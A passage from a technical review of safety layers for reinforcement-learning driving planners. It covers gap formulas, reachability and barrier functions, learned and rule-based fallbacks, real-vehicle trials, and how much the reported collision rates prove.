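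Projection also affects learning. It moves every unsafe command to the boundary of the safe set, so the car explores that boundary far more than the commands inside it. Engineers must decide whether to store the proposed command or the executed one in the replay buffer. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that off-policy methods may do better with the executed command, since it produced the reward. But the critic then gets no direct evidence about the blocked command, and the actor may keep proposing it.

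A layer can instead substitute a random safe action or a fixed emergency manoeuvre. In tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that replacing unsafe actions this way worked best on average across five learning algorithms. All the methods they tested kept the systems safe, and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the layer intervened improved training. They also tried rescaling the actor's output range to fit the safe range. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre, so it is poorly suited to driving situations where only hard braking is safe.

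### How large a gap is safe?

The simplest safety test asks whether the car could stop in time if the vehicle in front braked as hard as possible. Let $v_f$ and $v_l$ be the speeds of the following and leading vehicles, $b_f$ and $b_l$ their maximum braking rates, and $t_r$ the follower's reaction time. The gap must be at least

$$d_{\min}=v_f t_r+\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}-\frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}$$

The first two terms are the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last is the distance the leader needs. For a car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and both braking at 8 m/s², the result is 15 + 56.3 − 39.1 = 32.2 metres. Changing one assumption can more than double it:

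| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 32 m |
| Both brake at 5 m/s², as on a wet road | 43 m |
| The follower takes 1 second to react | 47 m |
| The follower brakes at 5 m/s², the leader at 8 m/s² | 66 m |
| The leader hits something and stops dead | 71 m |

A difference in braking ability between the two cars matters more than a wet road that affects both. If the layer allows a gap of 32 metres on the assumption that the follower can brake at 8 m/s², but the follower can only brake at 5 m/s², it hits the leader after 2.8 seconds at a relative speed of about 16 m/s.

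The formula compares only the points where the cars stop, which is not enough when the follower has better brakes. If the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 5 m/s², the formula gives a gap of 8.8 metres, but the cars need 12.5 metres because they come closest while both are still moving. Yan and colleagues use a separate formula for such cases.

For a lane change, the layer also has to check the gap behind. In the motorway scene described earlier, the faster car is 40 metres back and travelling at 36 m/s, while the self-driving car is travelling at 30 m/s. If the other driver takes a second to react and both cars can brake at 8 m/s², the rule requires a gap of 61 metres, so the layer blocks the lane change. This check has to rely on estimates of the other driver's reaction time and the other car's braking.

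### Reachable sets, barriers and short forecasts

Reachability analysis is more general than a distance rule. It calculates every position that the surrounding vehicles could reach within given limits, and accepts a manoeuvre only if the car stays clear of all those positions. The manoeuvre must also end in a state in which the car can remain safe, such as a standstill out of the way of traffic.

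The layer always holds a fallback manoeuvre that has already passed this test. If the layer cannot verify the planner's next action, the car carries out the fallback. Krasowski and colleagues prove by induction that a system that starts in a verified state and takes only verified actions stays safe. Their proof requires a model that covers everything the real vehicles might do.

Such a model can quickly become very conservative. If a car is travelling at 25 m/s and may brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s², its possible positions cover 5.5 metres of road after one second and almost 50 metres after three. Assuming that other drivers obey traffic rules makes these regions smaller but weakens the guarantee. Krasowski and colleagues call this weaker guarantee legal safety, under which an unavoidable crash caused by someone else does not count as a failure.

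A control barrier function describes safety with a single number, $h(s)$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The layer limits how fast this number may fall:

$$h(s_{k+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s_k),\qquad 0<\eta\le1$$

For example, let $h$ be the gap minus the distance the car travels in one second and a 5-metre margin. A car at 30 m/s, 45 metres behind a vehicle doing 25 m/s, has $h$ = 10 metres. With decisions every 0.2 seconds and $\eta$ = 0.1, the car may not accelerate. With $\eta$ = 0.05, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. With $\eta$ = 0.8, the rule has no effect yet, but if the car reaches the boundary ($h$ = 0) at the same speeds, it must brake at 5 m/s² or more for any $\eta$.

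The result holds only if the car can brake as hard as the function requires. If the car reached the same boundary while closing at 10 m/s, this function would require braking at 10 m/s², which may be more than the tyres can provide. A suitable function has to account for braking limits, and Krasowski and colleagues note that one is hard to find when obstacles move.

Model predictive control plans a short sequence of commands, carries out the first and then plans again. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines it with barrier functions on a simulated motorway. A planner based on a language model and trained with PPO chooses the lane, and the controller plans acceleration and steering for the next two seconds. A two-second plan cannot guarantee safety by itself, because a car braking from 30 m/s at 8 m/s² is still moving at 14 m/s when the plan ends, perhaps just in front of an obstacle.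 The plan therefore has to end in a state from which the car can stay safe, although with moving obstacles it may stay safe only for a while.

The controller can also fail to find any commands that meet all the constraints. Shu and colleagues therefore allow slack, which means the controller can break the barrier constraints slightly in exchange for a penalty. Their planner completed 100%, 98% and 84% of 60-second drives in light, medium and dense traffic, although they describe it as having safety guarantees. Two planners without slack completed 32% and 29% in light traffic, and 0% and 2% in dense traffic. Shu and colleagues attribute these lower rates mainly to the lack of slack, although the planners also differed in other ways. Slack helps the controller keep driving in difficult traffic, but the constraints cannot guarantee safety if the controller is allowed to break them.

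### What the guarantee depends on

Each of these methods can guarantee that the car will not crash only if its brakes, its sensors and the other drivers are no worse than the model assumes, and if it has a safe action to begin with. The distance example showed how much depends on the brakes, and sensor errors have similar effects. If the leading car is doing 23 m/s but the sensors report 25 m/s, the layer accepts a gap of 32 metres when 38 are required. If the sensors miss a vehicle altogether, the layer doesn't check the distance to it.

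The proof holds only if the car starts in a safe state. If another driver cuts in 10 metres ahead, there may be no action that is certain to avoid a crash. The proof then no longer applies, and the layer can only choose the least bad option.

Braking may not always be the best response. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) describes a simulated drive in which a car approached a red light as another vehicle entered its path from the side. Under the original planner, the car slowed down and was hit. Under the corrected planner, it sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s during three brief interventions and got past. A safety layer that could only brake might have made this situation worse.

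### A planner with eleven Q-networks

The framework of Yan and colleagues shows what happens when other drivers break the assumptions. It merges the two lane changes, which reduces the planner's five actions to four, and uses up to eleven Q-networks to choose among them. The first network chooses from all four actions. If its choice violates the distance rules, the planner uses one of four networks that each leave out one action. If the second choice also violates the rules, the planner uses one of six networks that each choose between two actions. If the third choice does too, the planner tries the one remaining action.

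The rules check whether each gap to the vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes is large enough, which gives 16 possible combinations. When all four gaps are too small, the table of safe actions lists only holding the current speed. This is a default for when the planner has no verified option, and nothing guarantees that it is safe.

In the training target, each network takes the maximum over all its own actions, including any that the rules would block in the next state. Kalweit and colleagues recommend masking those actions in the target. Without that mask, the network's values can include rewards from actions that the layer will later block.

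Yan and colleagues compared the design with several alternatives in CARLA. The simplest kept one Q-network and took its highest-valued action that passed the distance check. Another added their mapping rules, which, among other things, treat a vehicle near a lane line as a possible threat in both lanes. A third handed control to the IDM when the planner's action was unsafe. In the harder tests, cars in the next lane sometimes forced their way across. The table shows the share of episodes without a collision:

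| Test | One network with check | Check and mapping rules | IDM takeover | Eleven networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 100% | 100% | 89.1% | 100% |
| Merging | 100% | 100% | 48.2% | 100% |
| Leaving the motorway | 99.7% | 99.4% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 38.0% | 87.5% | 78.1% | 92.9% |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.3% | 95.4% |
| Leaving, forced lane changes | 66.6% | 85.8% | 75.1% | 92.7% |

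In ordinary traffic, a single network with a simple check did almost as well as the full design with eleven networks. With forced lane changes, the full design had 5 to 7 percentage points more collision-free episodes than the best alternative. Some alternatives used a different reward, so the extra networks may not explain all of the gain. On a road with more than two lanes, the full design had no collisions in ordinary traffic but crashed in 13.4% of episodes with forced lane changes.

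The poor result for IDM takeover in merging shows that a familiar rule-based driver isn't always a safe fallback. The IDM controls only a car's speed within its lane, but a merging car also has to find a gap and move into it.

The conditions were favourable in other ways. The planner received true positions and speeds from the simulator, and the only sensor was a collision detector. The car's top speed was 10 m/s, and it could see vehicles up to 50 metres away. That range would be too short for a stationary obstacle on a motorway, because a car travelling at 30 m/s would need 90 metres to stop, given the framework's braking limit of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second.

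### Other recent layered planners

Simple checks can also be enough when traffic is orderly. Mu, Zhang and Park (2026), in *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, trained Q-networks for connected cars that change lanes to form platoons, in which they follow one another closely. A mask allowed a lane change only if the time to collision with vehicles in the target lane was above 2.5 seconds. Another rule stopped two connected cars from moving into the same gap. Separate controllers kept a safe following distance and steered the car into the new lane.

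The three learned planners had no collisions in 100 episodes at each of three proportions of connected cars. MOBIL, which used its own braking test instead of the mask, had collisions in up to 2% of episodes. Mu and colleagues credit the layered design for the learned planners' lack of collisions. Getting the same result with three different planners supports their view.

The mask does not guarantee a safe gap, because two cars at the same speed have an infinite time to collision even if they are only 5 metres apart. At 20 m/s, with equal brakes and a half-second reaction time, the distance rule would require 10 metres. The steering controller doesn't correct this, because its calculation includes no constraint on other vehicles. Safety therefore also depended on the controllers that kept the following distance, and on fairly predictable traffic in which everyone wanted to drive at about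 20 m/s.

Some safety layers are learned. *SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to predict whether an action will lead to a collision. The model was fine-tuned on 20,000 examples from just before crashes and 20,000 from safe driving. When it predicts a high risk, rule-based actions such as emergency braking take over. Late in training, the average episode length was 24.9, compared with 23.3 for a plain DQN. The paper reports no collision rate, but an episode could end only in a crash or after 40 seconds. If those averages are in seconds, at least 38% of episodes with the learned layer still ended in a crash. A learned predictor can miss dangers that its examples did not cover, so it cannot provide the kind of guarantee that a verified model can.

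Guan and Li point out that a safety layer may block a dangerous action but leave the car in a state that the original planner cannot handle. Their method takes over when the original planner would eventually crash but a correction can still bring the car back to a state the planner can handle. It then returns control to the planner. They prove that this keeps the car safe after any disturbance from which such a recovery is possible.

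In practice, neural networks estimate which states are safe and recoverable, so the proof does not cover the tested system. On 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, the original planner crashed or left the drivable area in 244. The corrections fixed 117 of these, or 48%, but made 13 previously safe scenarios unsafe, so the total fell to 140, a net reduction of 43%. Retraining the whole planner fixed a similar share, 45.5%, but kept only 59.5% of the previously safe scenarios safe, compared with 99.1% for the corrections.

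### Does the layer do all the work?

If a safety layer prevents most of the crashes, the learned planner deserves little credit for safety. *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence that this can happen. It tested a DQN with a layer that cancelled a lane change if it predicted that the car would come too close to another vehicle. On a simulated 7-kilometre motorway loop, the DQN completed eight of ten laps without a collision with the layer and two without it. A random planner with collision-avoidance constraints completed six. Ten laps is a small sample, but the constraints seem to have contributed more to safety than learning did.

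In the division of work that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, the layer is supposed to provide the safety. The planner still affects how well the car drives. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the layered DQN changed lanes only nine times per lap, compared with 153 for the random planner, and was slightly faster. In the platooning study, where connected cars were rarest, the main learned planner kept 35% of them in platoons, compared with 28% for a rule-based planner with the same safety checks.

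A good planner can also make the car safer by relying less on an imperfect layer. Wang and colleagues' layer assumed that other cars would keep their speed and lane, and this assumption had fewer chances to fail when the planner avoided risky lane changes. Krasowski and colleagues tested a penalty for interventions, which encourages the planner to rely less on the layer. Without the penalty, a planner can learn to propose unsafe actions freely because the layer corrects them.

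These replies justify using a layer, but the safety claim then depends mainly on the layer's assumptions. How often the layer acts also matters. Guan and Li report that their corrections were active 1.2% of the time in scenarios that were already safe and 39% of the time in those that were not. A low collision rate with the layer active 39% of the time is weak evidence that the planner would be safe without it.

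The safety layer makes driving less efficient because it must reject every action it cannot prove safe, including many that would have been fine. Suppose a car travelling behind a lorry at 24 m/s needs to pull out in front of a car doing 30 m/s. With a one-second reaction time and both cars able to brake at 8 m/s², the distance rule requires a gap of 50 metres. If the layer assumes that the faster car can brake at only 5 m/s², the required gap rises to 84 metres, and in dense traffic the slower car may never be able to change lanes.

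Planning ahead can recover some of this loss. If the self-driving car hangs back from the lorry and speeds up to 30 m/s before pulling out, the required gap falls from 50 to 30 metres, assuming equal braking. A planner trained with the safety layer in its target can learn to do this, because it learns that the layer will block it from pulling out if it arrives at the lorry's speed.

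## What has been shown in real vehicles?

The best-documented trials of DDPG, SAC and related algorithms in real vehicles are small and closely supervised. A car has learned to follow a lane at up to 10 km/h, model cars have learned to race on an empty track, and a test vehicle has learned to drive around a campus with a person ready to take over. A planner with a rule-based backup has also driven an experimental car. Xiaomi and comma.ai have put planners into ordinary traffic, but those planners learned by PPO and imitation instead.

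### A lane on a private road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) describe their trial as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized autonomous car. The car was a modified Renault Twizy, a 500 kg electric two-seater with one camera in the middle of its roof. It had to follow the lane along 250 metres of private road.

The planner, trained with DDPG, received the camera image, the speed and the steering angle. It output a new steering angle and a target speed, and a conventional controller adjusted the throttle to reach that speed. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took control, so the return depended on how far the car got before then. An episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h. This setup needed no map and no measurement of the car's position in the lane.

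The discount factor was 0.9, which at about ten decisions per second gives a horizon of about one second. A car at 10 km/h travels less than 3 metres in that time. That horizon is long enough to keep a slow car in its lane, but too short to plan around traffic.

Kendall and colleagues chose the training settings in a simulator, then trained the networks from scratch on the car. After each intervention, the safety driver took about ten seconds to return the car to the middle of the lane. Meanwhile, the on-board computer updated the networks 250 times, which took about 25 seconds.

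| Planner | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Interventions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| DDPG, raw pixels | 35 | 299 m | 37 min | 1 |
| DDPG, encoded images | 11 | 196 m | 15 min | 0 |

The last planner used an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a small set of numbers from which another network can reconstruct it. The encoder had helped little in the simulator, but it made learning much more reliable on the real road, where the images were more complicated.

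The planner with the encoder drove less distance in training than the length of the road, so it apparently drove part of the route without practising it. The table gives only the best run for each planner, though, and DDPG's best and average runs can differ greatly, as they did in TORCS. There was also no traffic. If another driver wanted to use the road, the team could stop the episode and erase it from the training. Kendall and colleagues say their reward becomes less informative as the car improves, because interventions become rarer.

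Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp had already used Q-learning to steer a real car in 2007. They trained a planner on board the car to follow a GPS track in an area without obstacles. The reward depended on the measured distance from the track, so the planner got precise feedback at every step. The 2018 planner had to find the lane in camera images and learned mainly from the driver's interventions.

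### Racing at one-tenth scale

A model car can leave the track without hurting anyone, so researchers can let it learn near the limits of its grip. Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, trained SAC on board a 1:10 scale racing car. It learned to correct a classical controller instead of replacing it:

$$u = u_{\text{base}} + u_{\text{RL}}$$

The learned part could change the steering angle by up to 0.15 radians (about 9°), and could lower the target speed by up to 0.5 m/s or raise it by up to 2 m/s. Each planner trained for one battery charge, which lasted 20 to 33 minutes. The car exceeded 6.5 m/s (23 km/h), with no other cars on the track.

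The classical controller was also the backup. If the car left the track or pointed too far away from the reference line, the learned part switched off and the classical controller steered the car back to the line. The permitted angle grew after each clean lap and shrank after each departure from the track, so the planner had more freedom as it improved.

| Track and tyres | Average lap, classical controller | Average lap with SAC |
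|---|---|---|
| 41 m, high grip | 10.50 s | 9.56 s |
| 41 m, low grip | 13.45 s | 12.50 s |
| 34 m, high grip | 8.62 s | 7.97 s |

SAC made the car faster but less dependable. The classical controller completed 20 laps in each setting without leaving the track. With SAC, the car left the 41-metre track up to twice before completing 20 clean laps, and the 34-metre track five or six times. Most departures were slight corner cuts. On the low-grip tyres, however, SAC's lap times varied less than the classical controller's.

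Hildisch and colleagues also trained SAC without the classical controller's commands. After 82 minutes of training, it averaged 9.97 seconds on the longer track with high-grip tyres, which was still faster than the classical controller alone, but it left the track four times. The correction scheme had reached a better time with about a third of the training.

Some of what the planners learned was specific to the track. The researchers tested three planners trained on the longer track on the shorter one, without further training. One beat the classical controller after a single collision. The other two left the track so often that the researchers stopped the test. After one more battery charge of training on the shorter track, the planners averaged 7.93 seconds, slightly better than those trained there from scratch.

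### Campus roads with a human supervisor

Among pedestrians, nobody can let a car learn from its own collisions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a version of SAC on the campus roads of Tianjin University with a driver supervising throughout. The method uses no reward. Whenever the driver overrides the car, it labels the driver's action with a value of +1 and the car's rejected action with −1. Bootstrapping then spreads these values to moments when nobody intervened:

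$$y=\gamma\,\big(Z(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big)$$

This is SAC's target without the reward, and $Z$ is a sample from an estimated distribution of returns. If we ignore the entropy term, with $\gamma$ = 0.99 a situation that leads to a +1 action ten steps later gets a value of about 0.90. The planner therefore learns to prefer the driver's actions and the situations that lead to them.

Training took 100,000 steps at ten per second, or nearly three hours of driving. At first the car behaved almost randomly, and the driver took over often. Takeovers became less frequent, then more frequent again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, the car could complete the training route without help. In the tests it also stopped for a crossing pedestrian and, on a second route, drove through a busy junction. The paper's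 text gives no speed, route length or number of takeovers, so the result is hard to compare with other trials.

The team's simulator tests show why they wanted a supervisor. Ordinary SAC had about 7,900 collisions during a million training steps. With a person supervising, their method had 32 in 50,000 steps, about one-twelfth the rate. After training, it completed 83% of test drives, compared with 73% for SAC. But 32 collisions would still be far too many on a real campus, though a supervisor has less reason to be careful in a simulator.

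A planner that learns only from its supervisor also has no way to find out that overtaking would be better if the supervisor always stays behind slow vehicles. The same team addressed this in an earlier paper, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*. There, a second policy learns from an ordinary reward, and the car switches between the two policies according to how confident it is in each. The team reports road tests in complex traffic. They also cite an upper limit on the expected cumulative probability of failure during supervised driving:

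$$V\le\frac{\kappa+\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\gamma K'\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right)^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the probability that the supervisor takes an unsafe action, $\kappa$ is the probability that the supervisor fails to stop an unsafe action by the car, and $K'$ measures how much the supervisor tolerates before stepping in. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and both probabilities are one in a thousand, the limit is at least 20%. Even a very attentive supervisor therefore gives only a weak guarantee, and the limit no longer applies once the supervisor leaves.

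### A rule-based driver as the backup

Self-driving cars often already have a rule-based planner. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) let a learned planner take over from a rule-based one only when the rules seemed to be working poorly and confidence in the learned planner was high. In a simulated two-lane roundabout, the combination did better than either planner alone.

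Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, apply a similar idea to a DQN. They train $n$ Q-networks on different samples of the data and count how many of them prefer the learned planner's action to the rule-based one:

$$P(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[Q_k(s,a_{\text{RL}})>Q_k(s,a_{\text{rule}})\big]$$

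Suppose the learned planner selects a left turn in front of an oncoming car, where the rules call for waiting. If seven of ten networks estimate a higher value for turning than for waiting and the threshold is 0.9, the car waits. For the car to turn, the average value of turning must also be higher than that of waiting, and the training data must include enough similar cases.

This method has a better fallback than Hoel and colleagues' ensemble, because a rule-based planner can do more than brake hard. But the claim that the car always drives at least as well as its rules holds only if the networks correctly estimate which action is better. If all ten wrongly rate turning as better, the car turns. Zhou and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated left turn.

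In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested a related method on an experimental vehicle, which they also demonstrated at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. They report that the method matched or outperformed the car's default planner at every stage of learning. This is encouraging, but a car that falls back on its default planner whenever confidence is low could achieve much the same while rarely using the learned planner, so the share of decisions each planner made matters as much as the overall result. The team's leader, Yang Diange, said that large-scale testing on open roads was still to come, according to Ukranews' *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self driving safety*.

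### What separates a simulator from a car

Most of these trials trained the planner on the vehicle itself, which avoided the differences between simulator and car. A planner trained in simulation has to handle those differences when it first drives on a road.

A steering command takes effect at once in a simple simulator, but after a delay in a real car. If the delay is 0.2 seconds at 30 m/s, the car travels 6 metres before the correction begins, and if it is pointing 2° away from the lane direction, it drifts 21 centimetres sideways in that time. Delay also hides part of the state, because the planner cannot tell from the car's position and speed whether a correction is already on its way. Hildisch and colleagues gave their planner its previous command as an input, which supplies some of the missing information.

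*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, used for openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. The simulation includes delayed steering, wind and other effects, and it varies the car's response during training so the planner cannot rely on one exact response. Relying on one would have made the weaving described earlier more likely.

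Tyres matter most near the limits of grip. The racing team's high-grip tyres had a friction coefficient of about 1.01 and the others about 0.75. By simple physics, the second set needs about 35% more distance to stop, and the classical controller's average lap took 28% longer on it. A planner trained with the wrong friction value would brake too late or corner too fast. *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that CARLA lacks the precise vehicle dynamics that model predictive control would need, which makes it a poor place to learn this kind of driving.

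Perception errors can make a simulator a misleading guide to planner design. If Kendall and colleagues had tested only in their simulator, they would have had little reason to use the image encoder that worked so well on the real road. A planner can also learn to exploit errors in simulated images. One of comma.ai's simulators shifts recorded images to show what the camera would see from a slightly different position. The images become more distorted as the car strays further from the recorded path, so the planner could use the distortion as a cue for how to steer. Goff and colleagues made this harder by adding noise that limited how much information the planner received about each image.

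*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a way to deal with errors in the list of surrounding vehicles. Xiaomi's engineers trained their planner mostly on accurate descriptions of the scene, but mixed in recorded output from the car's own perception software, including its mistakes. This gives the planner practice with errors that really occur.

Other drivers' reactions are the hardest part to simulate. Vehicles replayed from recordings don't make room for the car or respond when it pulls out, and rule-based drivers always respond according to the same formula. Xiaomi therefore used self-play to train the version of its planner that drives real cars, with copies of the planner controlling some of the surrounding vehicles. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that self-play traffic becomes more skilful as the planner improves, so nobody has to design harder scenes.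 However, this traffic may not resemble human traffic. Some researchers also train such planners to imitate people, which makes their behaviour more human but also makes it depend on the recorded drives.

It is also difficult to test whether self-play helps. Xiaomi's engineers found only a small benefit on nuPlan. They attribute this to the benchmark, where reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and a planner is not rewarded for interacting more naturally. A test with real drivers would be more informative, but *DriveZero* does not report an on-road comparison.

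### Q-learning, PPO and imitation in 2026

Xiaomi trained its planner with PPO, without human demonstrations. The planner controls how quickly the steering angle and the acceleration change. The nuPlan version trained for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, which simulated up to 196,608 scenes at once. If every update used a full set of simulated drives, the planner made about 52 billion decisions during training, equivalent to 330 years of driving.

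This amount of simulation helps to explain PPO's popularity. PPO cannot keep reusing old data, which is a serious drawback when data are scarce but matters much less when a simulator can produce centuries of driving in a day. The trials that learned on the vehicle used DDPG or versions of SAC, which can keep reusing old data. Methods that do this therefore still have a clear advantage for learning directly on a car.

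On nuPlan's main scenarios, the Xiaomi planner scored 95.2 out of 100 when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and 94.3 when the IDM controlled them. Replaying the human driver's recorded path scored 93.5 and 80.3 in the same two tests. The planner's lead in the second test is weak evidence that it drives better than people, because a recording cannot respond when the traffic around it changes.

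Xiaomi has also put the planner in a small fleet of cars and demonstrated it on a crowded city road, where separate perception software supplied the positions of other vehicles. *DriveZero* does not report the speed, distance or number of interventions for these drives, so they show that a PPO planner can control a car in dense traffic, but not how often it needs intervention.

An optional addition to the Xiaomi planner chooses actions in a similar way to a Q-network. The planner scores up to 64 possible actions by simulating each for five steps and adding a learned estimate of the return after that. It switches from its usual action only if another scores better by a set margin. Unlike a plain DQN, it can use the simulation to correct some errors in the value estimate. The addition raised the planner's average nuPlan score from 93.0 to 93.6.

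PPO is also common in simulator-only research. Lim and colleagues' PPO planner chooses an acceleration and a sideways offset of up to 3.5 metres, which a trajectory planner turns into a smooth path that the car can follow. On two CARLA benchmarks, its success rate was 8% and 19% higher than that of the best reinforcement learners that output steering and throttle directly. A SAC actor would also suit this arrangement, so the result is stronger evidence for leaving some of the work to conventional software than for using PPO.

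openpilot learns by imitation, but not simply by copying recordings. Its planner drives in a simulator built from real journeys, so it experiences the results of its own mistakes. A second model, which can see where the human driver ended up, works out how to return to that path, and the planner learns to copy its answer. Without this practice, a planner trained only on recordings passed 5 of 24 tests of returning to the lane centre. Two planners trained in different simulators passed all 24, even though they predicted the recorded human paths less accurately.

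Reinforcement learning offers similar practice in recovering from mistakes. In one example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner that starts close to the edge of the road slows down and steers back if it was trained by self-play, but drifts off the road if it was trained by imitation. Q-learning provides this practice too, so this benefit does not explain why developers choose PPO instead.

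Goff and colleagues deployed both of their simulator-trained planners to openpilot users and collected data from 500 of them over about two months. The planners controlled only the steering, while a conventional system set the speed using radar. The human driver remained responsible.

| Training simulator | Trips | Share of distance with openpilot engaged | Share of time engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
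| Shifted recorded images | 47,047 | 48% | 28% |
| Learned video model | 40,026 | 52% | 30% |

This is far more driving than in the Q-learning and SAC trials with a reported length, and it took place on ordinary roads. But the share of driving with the system engaged measures how useful people found it, not how safely it would drive alone, because drivers could switch it off whenever they expected trouble.

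Researchers still use Q-networks in new designs, such as the eleven-network planner that Yan and colleagues tested in CARLA. The planners that Xiaomi and comma.ai describe do not use a Q-network to choose actions. Other companies may publish less about how their planners learn, and a company's silence is not evidence of whether its cars use a Q-network.

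## How much do the reported collision rates prove, and what would prove more?

The reported collision rates prove little about how often a planner would crash on real roads. A DQN planner that has no collisions in 1,000 drives of 800 metres could still crash once every 267 km, about 3,000 times the rate of police-reported crashes for American drivers. Longer tests narrow the range of crash rates consistent with the results. Engineers can also search for failures deliberately, and can sometimes prove that a network never makes a particular mistake.

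### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

DQN results differ widely between studies. Hoel and colleagues' convolutional planners completed 1,000 test episodes without a collision in 2018. *A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making* (Gao, Qu and Chen, 2025) cites that work as the source of its DQN baseline, but the baseline crashed in 53.3% of drives.

| Study | Task | Training seeds | Test drives | Successful drives |
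|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel and colleagues, 2018 | Three-lane motorway, 800 m | 5 | 1,000 per test | 100% (convolutional network) |
| Wang and colleagues, 2019 | Three-lane motorway loop, 6.9 km | Not stated | 10 | 20% |
| Gao and colleagues, September 2025 | CARLA, 100 slow cars | Not stated | Not stated | 46.5% |
| Anvar and colleagues, November 2025 | highway-env, after 20,000 training steps | 1 | 100 | 63% |
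| Anvar and colleagues, November 2025 | highway-env, after 50,000 training steps | 1 | 100 | 89% |
| Shu and colleagues, December 2025 | highway-env, 60 s, light / medium / dense traffic | Not stated | 100 each | 67% / 24% / 7% |

The drives differ in length, which affects the success rate. Suppose a planner has the same risk of crashing in every second and completes 89% of 40-second drives, the default length in highway-env. It would complete 84% of 60-second drives and only about 37% of laps on Wang and colleagues' loop, which took nearly six minutes each. The longer drive would therefore explain part of the gap between 89% and their 20%.

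Traffic density can matter even more. Shu and colleagues trained and tested a DQN separately at each density. In dense traffic, its average drive covered only 165 metres.

Two planners called DQN may also have little in common. Anvar and colleagues' planner received four numbers (its own speed and the time to collision in three lanes) and trained for at most 50,000 steps, while the lorry planner received 27 numbers and trained for 2 million steps. Convolutional networks did best in Hoel and colleagues' tests, but the one Shu and colleagues trained completed 4% of drives in light traffic and none in medium or dense traffic.

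### How a weak baseline flatters a new method

A new method's apparent advantage depends partly on how well the researchers trained the older method. In Anvar and colleagues' study, the DQN's success rate rose by 26 percentage points between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps. A new method that only matched the 50,000-step DQN would have looked 26 points better if compared with the DQN at 20,000 steps.

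Unequal tuning has a similar effect. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 5 points. Researchers who try 20 settings for their own method and report the best will typically get a score about 9 points above the average. If they try only one setting for the baseline, their method will appear about 9 points better.

Gao and colleagues' new planner, trained with PPO, succeeded in 87.8% of drives. Besides the current sensor data, it received an image of the road from above and predictions of where other cars would go. With only the current sensor data, PPO succeeded in 47.6% of drives, almost the same as the DQN. The extra information explains most of the gain, so the comparison is weak evidence that PPO is better than Q-learning. Gao and colleagues also do not say how they tuned the DQN. Their published percentages add up to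 101% for the new planner and 98% for a version without predictions, so at least some of the figures are wrong.

Hoel and colleagues did not tune their planners systematically either, because that would have taken too much computation. They started from settings that had worked on Atari games and adjusted them informally. Their fully connected network, which crashed in 14% of episodes when it also controlled speed, might have done better with other settings.

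### What 1,000 clean drives can rule out

If a planner crashes with probability $p$ on each drive, the chance that it completes $n$ independent drives without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true crash rate were above this limit, more than 95% of such tests would have at least one crash.

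| Drives without a crash | Upper bound on crashes per drive | Equivalent for 800 m drives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | One crash per 3 km |
| 100 | 3.0% | One crash per 27 km |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | One crash per 267 km |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | One crash per 800,000 km |

A thousand episodes of 800 metres amount to only 800 km, or about nine hours at the lorry's top speed.

Pooling the 2018 tests could lower the upper bound on the crash rate to one per 44,000 km, which is still about 18 times the American rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km. The convolutional planner that controlled its own speed was tested every 50,000 training steps and had no collisions after about 400,000 steps with any of its five seeds. If every test used new episodes, that makes about 165,000 collision-free drives, or 132,000 km. But the total combines many versions of the network, while a car would use only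 one.

Small tests can sometimes detect large differences. On Wang and colleagues' loop, the DQN completed eight of ten laps with the safety layer and two without it. If the layer made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But hand-written lane-change rules completed six laps, as did random lane choices with the same safety constraints. If the DQN with the safety layer were no better than either, a gap of two laps or more would arise about 63% of the time. The crash rate of the DQN with the safety layer could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 56% per lap.

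### One seed is one trained planner

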